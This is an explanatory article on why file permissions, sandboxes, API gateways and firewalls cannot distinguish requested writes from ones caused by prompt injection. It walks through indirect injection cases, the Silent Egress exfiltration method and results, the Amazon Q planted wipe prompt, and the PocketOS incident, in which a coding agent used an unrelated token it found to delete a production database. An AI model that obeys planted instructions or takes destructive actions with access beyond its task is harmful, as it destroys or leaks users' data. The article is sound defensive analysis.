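# Why infrastructure access controls cannot tell a legitimate write from a destructive one caused by prompt injection

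## How an agent's decision becomes a write

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. People use agents to edit code, sort files, answer email and update records, and much of this work requires the ability to create, overwrite and delete data. Computers have long used access controls, which allow or deny a request according to who makes it, which object it affects and which operation it would perform. For example, an operating system checks file permissions before it deletes a file, and a company's servers check credentials before they accept a change to a database.

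These rules work less well for agents because text that an agent reads on a web page, in an email or in a file can change what it does next. An attacker who writes that text can sometimes get the agent to delete a folder that its user wanted to keep. The operating system receives the deletion from the user's own program, under the user's account, in the same form as a deletion the user asked for. Whether an access control can tell the two apart depends on what information accompanies the request from the model to the disk.

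### From the user's words to a tool call

Take a user who types "delete reports/2025" to an agent on her laptop, where `reports/2025` is a folder of old files. The agent program sends the model a body of text, the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. The model can answer in prose, or it can emit a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with named arguments. Here it emits `delete_file` with the argument `path` set to `reports/2025`. (Suppose that the tool accepts folders as well as files.)

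When an agent deletes data, the model requests the deletion and the application carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this as a contract between model and application. The application lists the operations it offers and the shape of their inputs. The model returns a tool name and arguments, the application's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The application repeats this cycle until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes much the same loop in five steps, with the model receiving the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and the tool's output together on the second pass.

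Outside text can enter the context on that second pass. If the user had instead asked for a summary of a web page, the model would emit a call to fetch the page, the agent program would fetch it, and the page's text would join the user's request in the context. Both companies' formats mark the page as a tool result, although Anthropic's puts that result inside a message with the user's role. The agent program can therefore still distinguish the user's words from the page's.

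The model is less able to tell trusted text from untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, points out that a language model processes both as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments on which it computes. Developers can put explicit delimiters around the untrusted text, but according to the paper, persistent attackers have consistently found ways past them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no distinction between data and instructions, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

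### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text an agent reads that causes it to act against the wishes of the person it works for. NIST, the American standards institute, divides it into direct and indirect forms, according to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, as when a member of the public persuades a company's customer-service agent to break the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will retrieve.

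*AgentVisor* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence, puts the distinction in symbols. It treats the agent as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that takes the system instruction $I_{sys}$, the user's query $I_u$ and the retrieved context $C$, and returns a tool call $T$:

$$T = \mathcal{A}(I_{sys}, I_u, C)$$

A direct attack adds a malicious instruction $\delta$ to $I_u$, while an indirect attack adds it to $C$ and leaves $I_u$ unchanged. Different sets of inputs can produce the same $T$. For example, a request to delete `reports/2025` with harmless context can produce the same tool call as a request for a summary with a poisoned page in the context.

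An injected action can be a write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes SpAIware, an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's "Memories", which persist between conversations. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker only needed a way to put text in front of the model, not a password or a flaw in the operating system.

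Deleting a folder takes one more step than emitting the call, because the agent program has no direct access to the disk either.

### From the tool call to the kernel

The agent program takes the path from the tool call and sends the kernel a request to act on it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory and devices. A program's request to the kernel is called a system call. On Linux, programs delete files with the system call `unlink` or the newer `unlinkat`. To remove a folder with files in it, a program removes the files first and then the empty folder, so one tool call becomes several system calls.

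The `unlinkat` system call carries very little information. The Linux manual's *unlink(2)* page lists three arguments, which are a reference to a directory, a path, and a set of flags. The only flag currently defined makes the call remove a directory instead of a file. A relative path such as `reports/2025` starts from the directory that the first argument refers to, or from the process's current working directory.

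The arguments do not include the user's identity, because the kernel already has it. For each process, or running program, the kernel stores user and group IDs that it uses to check permissions. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, a child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs. An agent that the user starts from her terminal therefore runs under her user ID, and a shell command that the agent launches normally does too. The kernel generally checks permissions against the "effective" user ID, but for files Linux uses a separate filesystem ID, which normally has the same value.

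The kernel now applies its access control by checking whether the process's identity may write to the directory that contains the target file. The directory's permissions decide because deleting a file changes the directory that lists it. If the check fails, the call returns an error and the file stays. If it succeeds and no other restriction applies, the kernel removes the file's name from the directory.

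A process that can act in this way has ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every request it makes, whatever prompted the request. It only has to name an object and an operation. It does not present a token tying the permission to the task the user just set, and the usual interface for deleting a file has no parameter for one. Unix and Windows both work like this by default, since programs run with the authority of the user who started them. This suits a text editor, whose deletions follow from its code and its user's clicks. But an agent's tool calls carry the same authority whether they were prompted by the user's request or by text on a stranger's web page.

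*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap by looking in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. It found 11 with essentially the same semantics, none of which concerned identity and privilege. In Li and colleagues' account, the agent has no principal of its own, meaning no separate identity to which a system could grant fewer rights than the user has. User requests, tool output and file contents all lead to actions with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow that authority from outside, but as Li and colleagues observe, they add no second level of privilege within the agent. Most of these verdicts rest on documentation and the researchers' own analysis, and the study did not measure how often attacks succeed. The point about identity doesn't depend on attack statistics, however, because it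 follows from the way processes inherit their IDs.

### Where the reason drops out

The reason for the deletion is lost when the model emits the tool call. Until then, the context holds the user's words and the page's words, each with a label. The tool call contains a tool name, the arguments, and an identifier that later matches the result to the call, but no field that records whose words led to it.

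A developer could add such a field, say an argument named `reason`. But the same model would fill it in after reading the same page, so an attacker who can steer the deletion can try to steer the stated reason too. The field would record the model's account of its action, which is weaker evidence than a record of what caused the action.

At this stage the agent program still has the whole conversation in memory. A check placed here could compare the proposed deletion with the user's request and try to infer whether she wanted it. After the system call, an ordinary permission check cannot access the conversation. The kernel has an identity, an operation and a path. It also has the process ID and the time, but neither shows who wanted the deletion. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a control layer above the kernel and argue more generally that the process abstraction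 "cannot represent intent, goal progress, delegation context, or policy compliance".

With conventional software, someone can determine in advance what each permission is for. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app. Its developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks, and an analyst can read its code to see why it needs each permission. An agent has no such fixed program to inspect, because the model chooses its actions during the task, based partly on text that nobody had seen when the user granted the permissions.

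### Five cases

Writes with the same identity, path and operation can arise in very different situations. In the five cases below, the agent runs under the user's account, which has permission to write anywhere in `reports`, including the folders `reports/2025` and `reports/2026`.

| Case | The user asks for | The agent reads | The agent tries to delete | Does the user want this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
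| 1 | Deletion of `reports/2025` | Nothing hostile | `reports/2025` | Yes |
| 2 | A summary of a web page | An instruction on the page to delete `reports/2025` | `reports/2025` | No |
| 3 | Deletion of `reports/2025` | A file in that folder with an instruction to delete `reports/2026` too | Both folders | Only `reports/2025` |
| 4 | A summary of a web page | An instruction on the page to delete a system file | The system file | No |
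| 5 | "Do the clean-up described in ticket 41" | Ticket 41, from a colleague or altered by an attacker | Whatever the ticket names | It depends on who wrote the instruction |

In all of them, the attacker controls only some text, which may mislead the agent but does not compromise its software. *AgentVisor* likewise rules out any change to the agent, its system instruction, its tools or the environment in which they run. The credentials are therefore genuine, the kernel works as designed, and `delete_file` removes exactly the path it receives. Stolen passwords and doctored tools are a separate problem. An honest mistake by the model would look much like an attack at the kernel level, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for blocking prohibited actions whatever their cause.

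The user wants the deletion in case 1 and would object to it in case 2, but the system calls that perform it have the same arguments and come from a process with the same user ID. The agent has fetched a web page in case 2 and may not have in case 1, but many legitimate deletions also follow a web page fetch.

Case 3 is harder to spot from the outside because the user did ask for a deletion. The agent looks through `reports/2025` before removing it, opens a file, and reads a line saying that the 2026 folder is also obsolete. This time the system calls differ from the ones the user wanted because they name another path. Her account can delete that path too, and the kernel has no record that she asked to delete only the 2025 folder.

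Ordinary permissions handle only case 4 well. Suppose the page names `/etc/hosts`, a configuration file in a directory that only the administrator may change. The agent follows the page's instruction and makes the call, but the call fails because the kernel finds that the process's user ID has no write access to `/etc`. The file stays intact even though the injection succeeded against the model.

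In case 5, the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in a ticket, and she never typed a path herself. The agent should delete `reports/2025` if her colleague wrote that in the ticket, but it should not delete `reports/2026` if an attacker has since changed the year. A rule that agents must ignore every instruction in retrieved text would block the colleague's instruction as well as the attacker's.

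People often want agents to pick up new instructions while they work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent sees that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which gives a better answer. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such an adjustment from a prompt injection by the source of the text that triggered the change and by the scope of the change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a model cannot identify hostile text by asking whether the text affected its behaviour, since legitimate evidence affects behaviour too.

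The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a controlled demonstration similar to case 5. Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, loaded a packaged set of instructions named "ticket-work" and gave them the same trust as the developer's own request. Cursor already had the credentials and tool access needed to carry them out.

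## What file permissions and sandboxes check

When an agent requests that the kernel delete a folder, the kernel may apply several access controls in sequence, and any of them can block the deletion. Ordinary file permissions apply to every request. The other controls apply only if an administrator, the user or the agent's developer has set them up. The controls check different facts about a request.

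### What goes into each decision

Unix permissions are the oldest of these controls. Every file and folder has an owner, a group and nine mode bits, which determine whether the owner, members of the group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. The kernel compares the process's user ID with the owner and its group IDs with the group, and applies the bits of the first class that matches. To overwrite a file, a process needs the write bit on that file. Deleting a file depends on the write and execute bits of its folder, so a process can sometimes delete a file that it cannot edit.

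Mode bits describe only one owner and one group. An access control list adds entries for other named users and groups, so one colleague can edit a folder while another can only read it. Windows uses these lists as its main file permissions and has a separate right for deletion. The rules can be more detailed than mode bits, but the system still checks who is asking, for which file and for which operation.

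A file's owner controls both its mode bits and its access control list, which weakens them as a defence against the owner's agent. Suppose a user removes the write bit from the directory `reports/2026` to protect the files inside. The kernel will now refuse to delete them, but the agent can restore the bit with a shell command run under her account, because the kernel treats that command as the owner's.

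Mandatory access control enforces a policy that ordinary users cannot change. SELinux, which Android and Red Hat's Linux distributions use, attaches a label to every process and file. The administrator's policy lists which process labels may perform which operations on which file labels, and a request must pass this policy as well as the ordinary permissions. A process's label can depend on the program as well as the user, so an administrator could give the agent its own label and forbid it to delete files that the user's text editor may delete. However, SELinux can't distinguish deletions the user requested from those caused by prompt injection, because the same labelled process carries out both.

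Setting up an SELinux policy takes administrator rights, but Landlock, another Linux mechanism, lets an ordinary program restrict itself. The program lists folders and the operations permitted beneath each one, and the kernel enforces the list. From then on, neither the program nor any process it starts can lift the restriction. Landlock has separate rights for writing to a file and for removing one, so a developer could let an agent edit files without letting it delete them. However, a process that may write to a file can still destroy its data by overwriting it with blanks.

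Seccomp filters apply to system calls instead of files. A filter receives the call's number and the raw values of its arguments, and determines whether the kernel runs the call, returns an error or kills the process. In a call to `unlinkat`, the path argument is a memory address, and the filter cannot read the text stored there. A developer can therefore use seccomp to ban `unlinkat` entirely, but not to ban it only in certain folders.

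A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system. Whoever starts the container chooses which of the computer's folders to mount (make available inside it) and whether each is writable or read-only. Processes in the container cannot reach unmounted folders, and a write to a read-only mount fails no matter which user the process runs as.

Some containers are much harder to escape than others. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed security framework for agents, reports 37 published vulnerabilities over ten years in Docker, the standard container software, including five with a severity score above 9 out of 10. It reports one in gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the container and the computer's own kernel. A stronger container helps if an agent tries to break out, but it doesn't prevent deletions inside a folder that the user has mounted as writable,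 because the agent can make those without escaping.

### The common form

Apart from seccomp, these controls all have the same basic form:

$$\text{decide}(\text{subject}, \text{object}, \text{operation}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

File permissions and sandboxes check the subject, operation and object of a request, but not the reason for it. The subject is a user ID for mode bits, a label for SELinux, a restricted process for Landlock, and any process in the container for a read-only mount. The object is a file, folder, label or mount. Seccomp is a partial exception because its filters can check that the operation is a deletion, but not what is being deleted.

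*ClawLess* uses a formal model with much the same structure. Lu and colleagues write the permissions on an entity $e$, such as a file or a network connection, as $P(e, s)$. Here $s$ is a scope, such as the agent itself or a script that it has downloaded. Rules can pick out entities by path. For example, the following rule leaves the agent with no permissions on anything under `/secure`:

$$\text{Path}(e) \in \{\texttt{/secure/*}\} \Rightarrow P(e, \text{Agent}) = \emptyset$$

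The model's Append permission lets an agent add to a file without overwriting it, or create files in a folder without deleting any. That would suit an agent that only has to keep a log.

The model also allows rules that depend on earlier events, such as one that stops an agent from sending data over the network after it has read a sensitive file. Such a rule gives `decide` a fourth input, the history of the agent's operations, but this history doesn't record why the agent performed each one. Lu and colleagues don't try to recover the reason. They assume that hostile text will eventually turn any agent malicious, and they limit what the agent can do whether or not that has happened.

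Christodorescu and colleagues connect this kind of difficulty with the "semantic gap", a long-standing problem in computer security. They argue that fixed rules work best at an interface that exposes the information the rules depend on. They cite Android's permissions as a good fit because these sit between apps and the protected services. The file system is well suited to enforcing "nobody may change this folder", since the kernel has the path and the operation, but poorly suited to enforcing "the agent may change this folder if the user asked".

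### The five cases under one set of permissions

Suppose that the user has ID 1000, that she owns `reports` and everything in it, and that she can write to all of it. The administrator's account, root, owns `/etc`, and only root can write there. The five cases then produce these decisions:

| Case | What the kernel has to decide | Answer | Does the answer match the user's wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
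| 1. Requested deletion | (1000, `reports/2025`, delete) | Allow | Yes |
| 2. Injected deletion during a summary | (1000, `reports/2025`, delete) | Allow | No |
| 3. Requested deletion that an injection extends | (1000, `reports/2025`, delete) and (1000, `reports/2026`, delete) | Allow both | Only for `reports/2025` |
| 4. Injected deletion of a system file | (1000, `/etc/hosts`, delete) | Deny | Yes |
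| 5. Deletion that a ticket describes | (1000, whatever path the ticket names, delete) | Allow, if the path is in `reports` | It depends on who wrote the path |

The kernel blocks case 4 because of where the file is. It would also block it if the user had typed the request herself, so the block doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

In cases 2 and 3, the user loses a folder she wanted to keep, but for different reasons. In case 3 the rule is too coarse. The two requests name different folders, so a tighter rule can allow one and deny the other. For example, the user could mount `reports/2026` as read-only before she starts the agent. The agent could still delete the 2025 folder, but the injected deletion of `reports/2026` would fail.

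The unwanted request in case 2 is identical to the request in case 1, so any rule of the form above that denies the first also denies the second. Finer labels, longer paths and more kinds of operation don't help, because they have the same values in both cases.

The user can work around this by changing the rule between tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a read-only mode, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends for chatting or planning without making changes. If she switches to that mode before asking for a summary of a web page, the injected deletion in case 2 fails, and she can restore write access when she wants the folder gone. Her choice of mode then provides the information that distinguishes the two cases. But this works only for tasks that need no writes. An agent asked to read a bug report and fix the bug needs write access while the report is in its context.

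Case 5 is hard to settle with a tighter rule because the user relies on the ticket for the path. She could make `reports/2026` read-only if she knew that the ticket was supposed to name the other folder, but then she could have typed the path herself.

### Permissions can differ from file to file

A narrower rule can still stop an agent with write access to a folder from changing particular files in it. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile for Codex that makes the whole workspace writable but denies access to files named `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

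Cursor has published some of the rules it generates for macOS. Each one denies the `file-write*` operation on paths that match a pattern. They cover the `.vscode` folder, which holds editor settings, and `.git/hooks`, which holds scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. One rule blocks writes to Cursor's own configuration folder, except in a few subfolders such as those for rules and skills.

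A developer can write such rules for single files, but she cannot give a process one permission for writes that the user requested and another for writes that a web page prompted. The rules match path patterns, and the path is the same in both cases.

### What coding agents can write to by default

Under ordinary permissions, an agent can change anything its user can change, including her photographs and the source code of her other projects. Developers of coding agents therefore offer sandboxes, which use the operating system's own controls to restrict an agent's commands to a smaller area. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system, much as a container does, and Cursor uses Landlock. On macOS, all three use Apple's Seatbelt.

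Coding agents differ in whether their sandbox is on by default. OpenAI turns it on in Codex, while Anthropic leaves it off in Claude Code until the user enables it. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, which runs shell commands in a sandbox when they can work within its limits. Gemini CLI users can enable a sandbox with a command flag, an environment variable or a setting, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The table lists the defaults given in the developers' 2026 documentation.

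| Agent | Is the sandbox on? | Where sandboxed commands can write | Protected paths within that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes, by default | The workspace, which includes temporary folders such as `/tmp` | `.git`, `.agents`, `.codex` |
| Claude Code | Only if the user enables it | The working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` and others |
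| Cursor | Yes in Auto-review, for shell commands that can run in it | The workspace and temporary folders | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config`, `.vscode`, Cursor's sensitive settings |
| Gemini CLI | The user can enable it | The project folder | None listed |

Other products work similarly. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has a local sandbox that users must enable, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to turn sandboxing on where their system supports it. In the code editor Zed, sandboxed commands can write anywhere in the open project except to protected Git data. Docker's sandbox for agents mounts the current folder by default, and the agent can read, write and delete any file in it, including hidden files, build scripts and Git hooks.

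All of these designs leave the project writable because the agent's job is to change it. If the user starts an agent in `reports` with write access, the sandbox allows the deletions in cases 1, 2 and 3, and in case 5 if the ticket names a folder in `reports`. The sandbox does protect her photographs, which mode bits alone did not. Anthropic warns in its comparison of sandboxes, containers and virtual machines that an agent can still modify the code under any approach that mounts the project as writable.

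The protected paths are mainly meant to stop an agent from giving itself more access. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit Claude Code's settings could grant itself permissions or add a script that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Protecting these paths defends against injection by preventing an attacker from turning one successful command into lasting control, but it does not cover the user's own documents.

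How a sandbox treats the `.git` folder affects how much damage a deletion does. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, so if a sandboxed command deletes the project's files, the user can restore whatever she had already committed. Claude Code's sandbox protects only parts of the folder so that commands such as `git commit` work, but this means a hostile command could delete much of the local history too. Deletions are harder to undo in a folder without version control, as a folder of old reports may well be, and OpenAI recommends read-only mode for such folders.

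### Approvals and gaps in coverage

Sandboxes often replace approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, a shell command that changes files inside the sandbox usually runs without a prompt, even in a setting where the agent's file-editing tool would ask first. The exception is `rm` and `rmdir` commands that Claude Code recognises as targeting a critical path. Codex has an optional reviewer, a second agent that checks for destructive actions among other things, but it reviews only requests that already need approval, so it doesn't see actions that stay inside the sandbox. An injected deletion in the workspace may therefore get less scrutiny than a harmless command that needs the network.

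Cursor has a separate setting, File-Deletion Protection, that prevents the agent from deleting files automatically. It applies to the operation, so it interrupts both the requested deletion in case 1 and the injected one in case 2. The user can then approve the first and refuse the second because she knows what she asked for, which is information the operating system lacks. But her attention is limited, and the developers introduced sandboxes partly to give her fewer prompts to answer.

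A sandbox also restricts only the processes inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Li and colleagues tested such separate checks in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that they applied to individual tools instead of the whole process, so a write that the file tool blocked could go through the shell. An operating-system restriction on the whole process doesn't have this weakness. Anthropic notes that such a boundary holds whatever command the model chose, even one that does more than its name suggests.

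Users can close part of the gap by running the entire agent in a container or a virtual machine, which Anthropic recommends for unattended work without approval prompts. By default, when a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, though in most modes a person or a second model must approve the retry. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without one unless the user or an administrator has set it to exit instead. Even case 4 would then depend on ordinary file permissions alone.

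### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025, an attacker placed malicious code in the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

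News reports at the time described the planted code as a prompt that told the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. AWS's bulletin refers only to "malicious code". *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that the code was designed to call the Q Developer command-line program when the extension started.

AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had prevented it from running, so it changed no services or customer environments. The company revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to stop using existing copies because they still contained the inactive code.

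The incident differs from the five cases because the attacker altered the agent's software, but it involves both of the failures described above. The GitHub token was a coarse rule, and a token without permission to commit to the repository would have kept the attacker out. If the code had worked and the agent had followed the reported prompt on an unsandboxed machine, the kernel would have received the deletions from the developer's own account, and her file permissions would have allowed them for anything she could delete herself.

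## What API gateways and network boundaries check

Agents often change data on other companies' servers, where the permissions on the user's computer don't apply. To delete something there, an agent sends a request to the service's API, the interface that other programs use to access the service. The request first crosses a network boundary, such as a firewall, that restricts which computers can connect to each other. It then reaches an API gateway, a server that checks each request before passing it to the service.

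Suppose that the user's company moves her reports to an online document service. She asks her agent to delete the 2025 folder, and the agent program sends this request:

```
DELETE /v1/folders/reports-2025 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.docs.example
Authorization: Bearer [the user's token]
```

The first line gives the operation, called the method, and the path of the object. The last line contains a bearer token, which the service issued when she connected the agent to her account. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so the agent only has to attach it to the request.

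### Through the gateway

Gateways differ in their details, but many perform the five checks below. The last column gives an injected request that each check would stop.

| Check | What the gateway examines | Why this request passes | An injected request that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token validation | The token's signature, issuer and expiry date | The service issued the token, and it is still valid | Any request with an expired token |
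| Permitted operations | The permissions attached to the token | They include deleting folders | Adding an administrator to the account |
| Path and method | Whether the API offers this method on this path | The API offers `DELETE` on folders | `DELETE` on the audit log |
| Schema | The format of the folder's ID and of any further data | `reports-2025` is a well-formed ID | A folder ID with a database command added to it |
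| Rate limit | The number of recent requests with this token | It is the first request for an hour | The 61st deletion in a burst, under a limit of 60 |

The request passes all five checks in both case 1 (the requested deletion) and case 2 (the injected one). The agent program builds the request from the same tool call and attaches the same token, so the gateway receives identical text.

A gateway also receives the sender's network address and usually a header that names the client software. These might show that an agent sent the request, but they are the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a prompt injection caused it. A rule against deletions by agents would therefore also block the ones users want.

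*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) tested three small language models on network-management tasks, with hostile instructions planted in tickets, logs and similar documents. Without a defence, 82.5% of 240 attack runs ended in an unsafe action. Banning the tool that changes device settings outright reduced this to 5%, but also blocked the correct action in all 30 runs where the change had genuine approval.

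Shayoni and colleagues also tested a gate that looked up each change in a separate approval record. It allowed all 30 approved changes and none of the unsafe actions. The gate succeeded because the record contained information that the tool call lacked. They assumed that attackers couldn't edit the record. The tools were simulated, so the study measured which actions the models chose and the defences allowed, not damage to a real network.

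### Why a rate limit cannot stop a single call

Rate limits work well against an agent that deletes files one at a time. A common design allows a burst of up to $b$ requests and then $r$ more per second, so at most $b + rt$ requests get through in $t$ seconds. If one request can destroy at most $d$ files, the total damage $D$ has an upper bound:

$$D(t) \leq d\,(b + rt)$$

With $b = 60$ and $r = 1$, an agent that deletes 10,000 files individually needs about two and three-quarter hours, which gives someone a chance to notice and revoke the token. But if the API can delete a whole folder in one request, $d$ is 10,000 and the first request deletes all the files. Lowering $b$ doesn't help, because any limit that lets the user delete one folder also lets an injected instruction do so.

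### Through the network boundary

The request passes through a firewall as it leaves the company's network on its way to the gateway. The firewall compares the connection's source address, destination address and port with a list of rules. The port is a number that identifies a service on the destination computer, and encrypted web traffic normally uses 443. Many companies also keep an allowlist of permitted domains and block all others.

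The user's request goes from her laptop to the document service on port 443. The company allowlists `api.docs.example` because employees use the service every day, so the firewall lets the connection through in both case 1 and case 2.

A firewall has less information than the gateway because HTTPS encrypts the method, path, token and body of each request. The firewall can usually still read the domain name. The network gate in *RuntimeTickets* (2026), a paper on security rules for packaged agent instructions, has the same limitation. It allows or blocks each HTTPS connection based on the requested host when the connection opens, without access to the body.

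Some companies recover the hidden information by sending traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes such a proxy for agent sandboxes. It refuses any request that its rules on host, path and method don't allow. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes a way to confine compromised coding agents, adds a check on redirects, where a server sends the client to another address. Its network component follows a redirect only if the agent could have reached the new address without approval.

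A proxy that reads HTTP methods could allow the agent to fetch documents but not delete them. Like Codex's read-only mode, this would stop the injected deletion in case 2, but it wouldn't work for a task that includes deletions. For such a task, the proxy has to permit `DELETE`, and it can then check only the same method, path and host as the gateway.

### What a domain list does stop

A domain list is more useful when an injected instruction tells the agent to send data to the attacker's own server. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted at eBay, examines this kind of attack. The test agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small language model run locally, and the user's message was always "summarize this page". The agent program automatically fetched the page and added its text to a context that also held a secret, such as an API key. An instruction on the page told the agent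 to check its connection by requesting a URL that contained the secret.

The researchers hid the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of these 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs. The attacker's server received at least one request in 423 of them (88.1%). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, it received none.

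In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final response looked benign, so the user would have seen an ordinary summary with no sign that her key had left the computer. Checking the agent's responses would have missed most of these attacks, whereas a control on network traffic at least receives the request that carries the data.

The attack succeeded in 238 of the 240 runs that sent the secret in one request, so a limit on the number of requests would have offered little protection. Splitting the secret across requests succeeded less often, in 185 of 240 runs, but it can defeat filters that look for a complete key. Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7% of whole-secret runs and 26.3% of split runs. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives only 15.8% for the first three requests of split runs, which by its own definition can't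 be lower than the figure for the first request alone.

They then tested defences on one combination, running each defence 30 times. A warning in the system prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted made no difference by itself, but combining it with the warning reduced the rate to 56.7%. With a domain allowlist, the model still tried to send the secret in every run, but the allowlist blocked every attempt.

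The allowlist worked because the attacker's domain, `evil-collector.net`, was not on it. Lan and colleagues chose a domain that no reasonable list would include, and warn that real attackers can send data through compromised legitimate sites or trusted sites that redirect elsewhere. Another filter also blocked every attempt, partly by rejecting addresses whose path contained words such as "collect" or "steal". The example attacks used the path `/collect`, which an attacker could easily rename.

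The study deliberately favoured the attacker. It placed the secret in the context beforehand, used a minimal system prompt, and tested only one small model, so the 88.1% is not an estimate for current commercial agents. The allowlist result depends less on the model, because the list compares destinations and would block the same request from any agent.

### When the task needs the service

An attacker may be able to send stolen data through a domain that the agent is allowed to reach. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under strict security settings and allows them to reach 205 domains, including servers that receive logs for Datadog, a monitoring company. In principle, an attacker with a Datadog account could tell an agent to send stolen data to that account through an allowed domain. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) raises a similar problem with messaging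 platforms, whose servers connect agents to both harmless and malicious users.

Unwanted writes to a service are even harder to stop at the boundary. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that takes customer data from one system and updates Salesforce, a sales database. It recommends limiting the agent's network access to those two domains, which would prevent the agent from sending the data to a third party. But malicious instructions in a customer's record could still lead the agent to overwrite other customers' entries in Salesforce. Blocking that traffic at the boundary would also block the updates the agent is supposed to make.

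The same problem limits segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them. If a company put the user's agent in a zone that can reach the document service but not the payroll database, an injected instruction to delete payroll records would fail. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends this kind of restriction for internal addresses and administrative services, but gives the network layer a smaller role against attacks that stay within an application.

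Segmentation doesn't protect `reports-2025` from an injected deletion, because that request reaches the document service by the same route as the user's own requests. Smaller zones don't help either, because the 2025 and 2026 folders share an address and port, so a firewall cannot allow the deletion of one and block the deletion of the other. A gateway could make that distinction in case 3 with a rule that protects the 2026 folder's path.

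### The PocketOS deletion

Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. The agent did this by mistake, not because of prompt injection, and the API of Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, could not distinguish its request from one the company wanted.

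*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's interface gave no warning. The agent then sent a single `POST` request to `/graphql/v2`. The token was in a header, and the body contained the command `volumeDelete` and the ID of a production volume.

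Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which requests for very different operations usually go to the same path with the same method. A gateway therefore can't tell a deletion from a harmless query by path and method, and has to read the request body. In this case the body was well formed, and the token was valid and had permission for the deletion. A rate limit on destructive operations, which Crane complains the API lacked, wouldn't have stopped the first call.

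Railway deleted the volume immediately, in nine seconds by Crane's account. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, customers came to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

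Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data again. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, which fits Crane's first post, but Railway's account is the better source because Railway carried out the recovery.

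Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, whether or not customers set up their own. He explains that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

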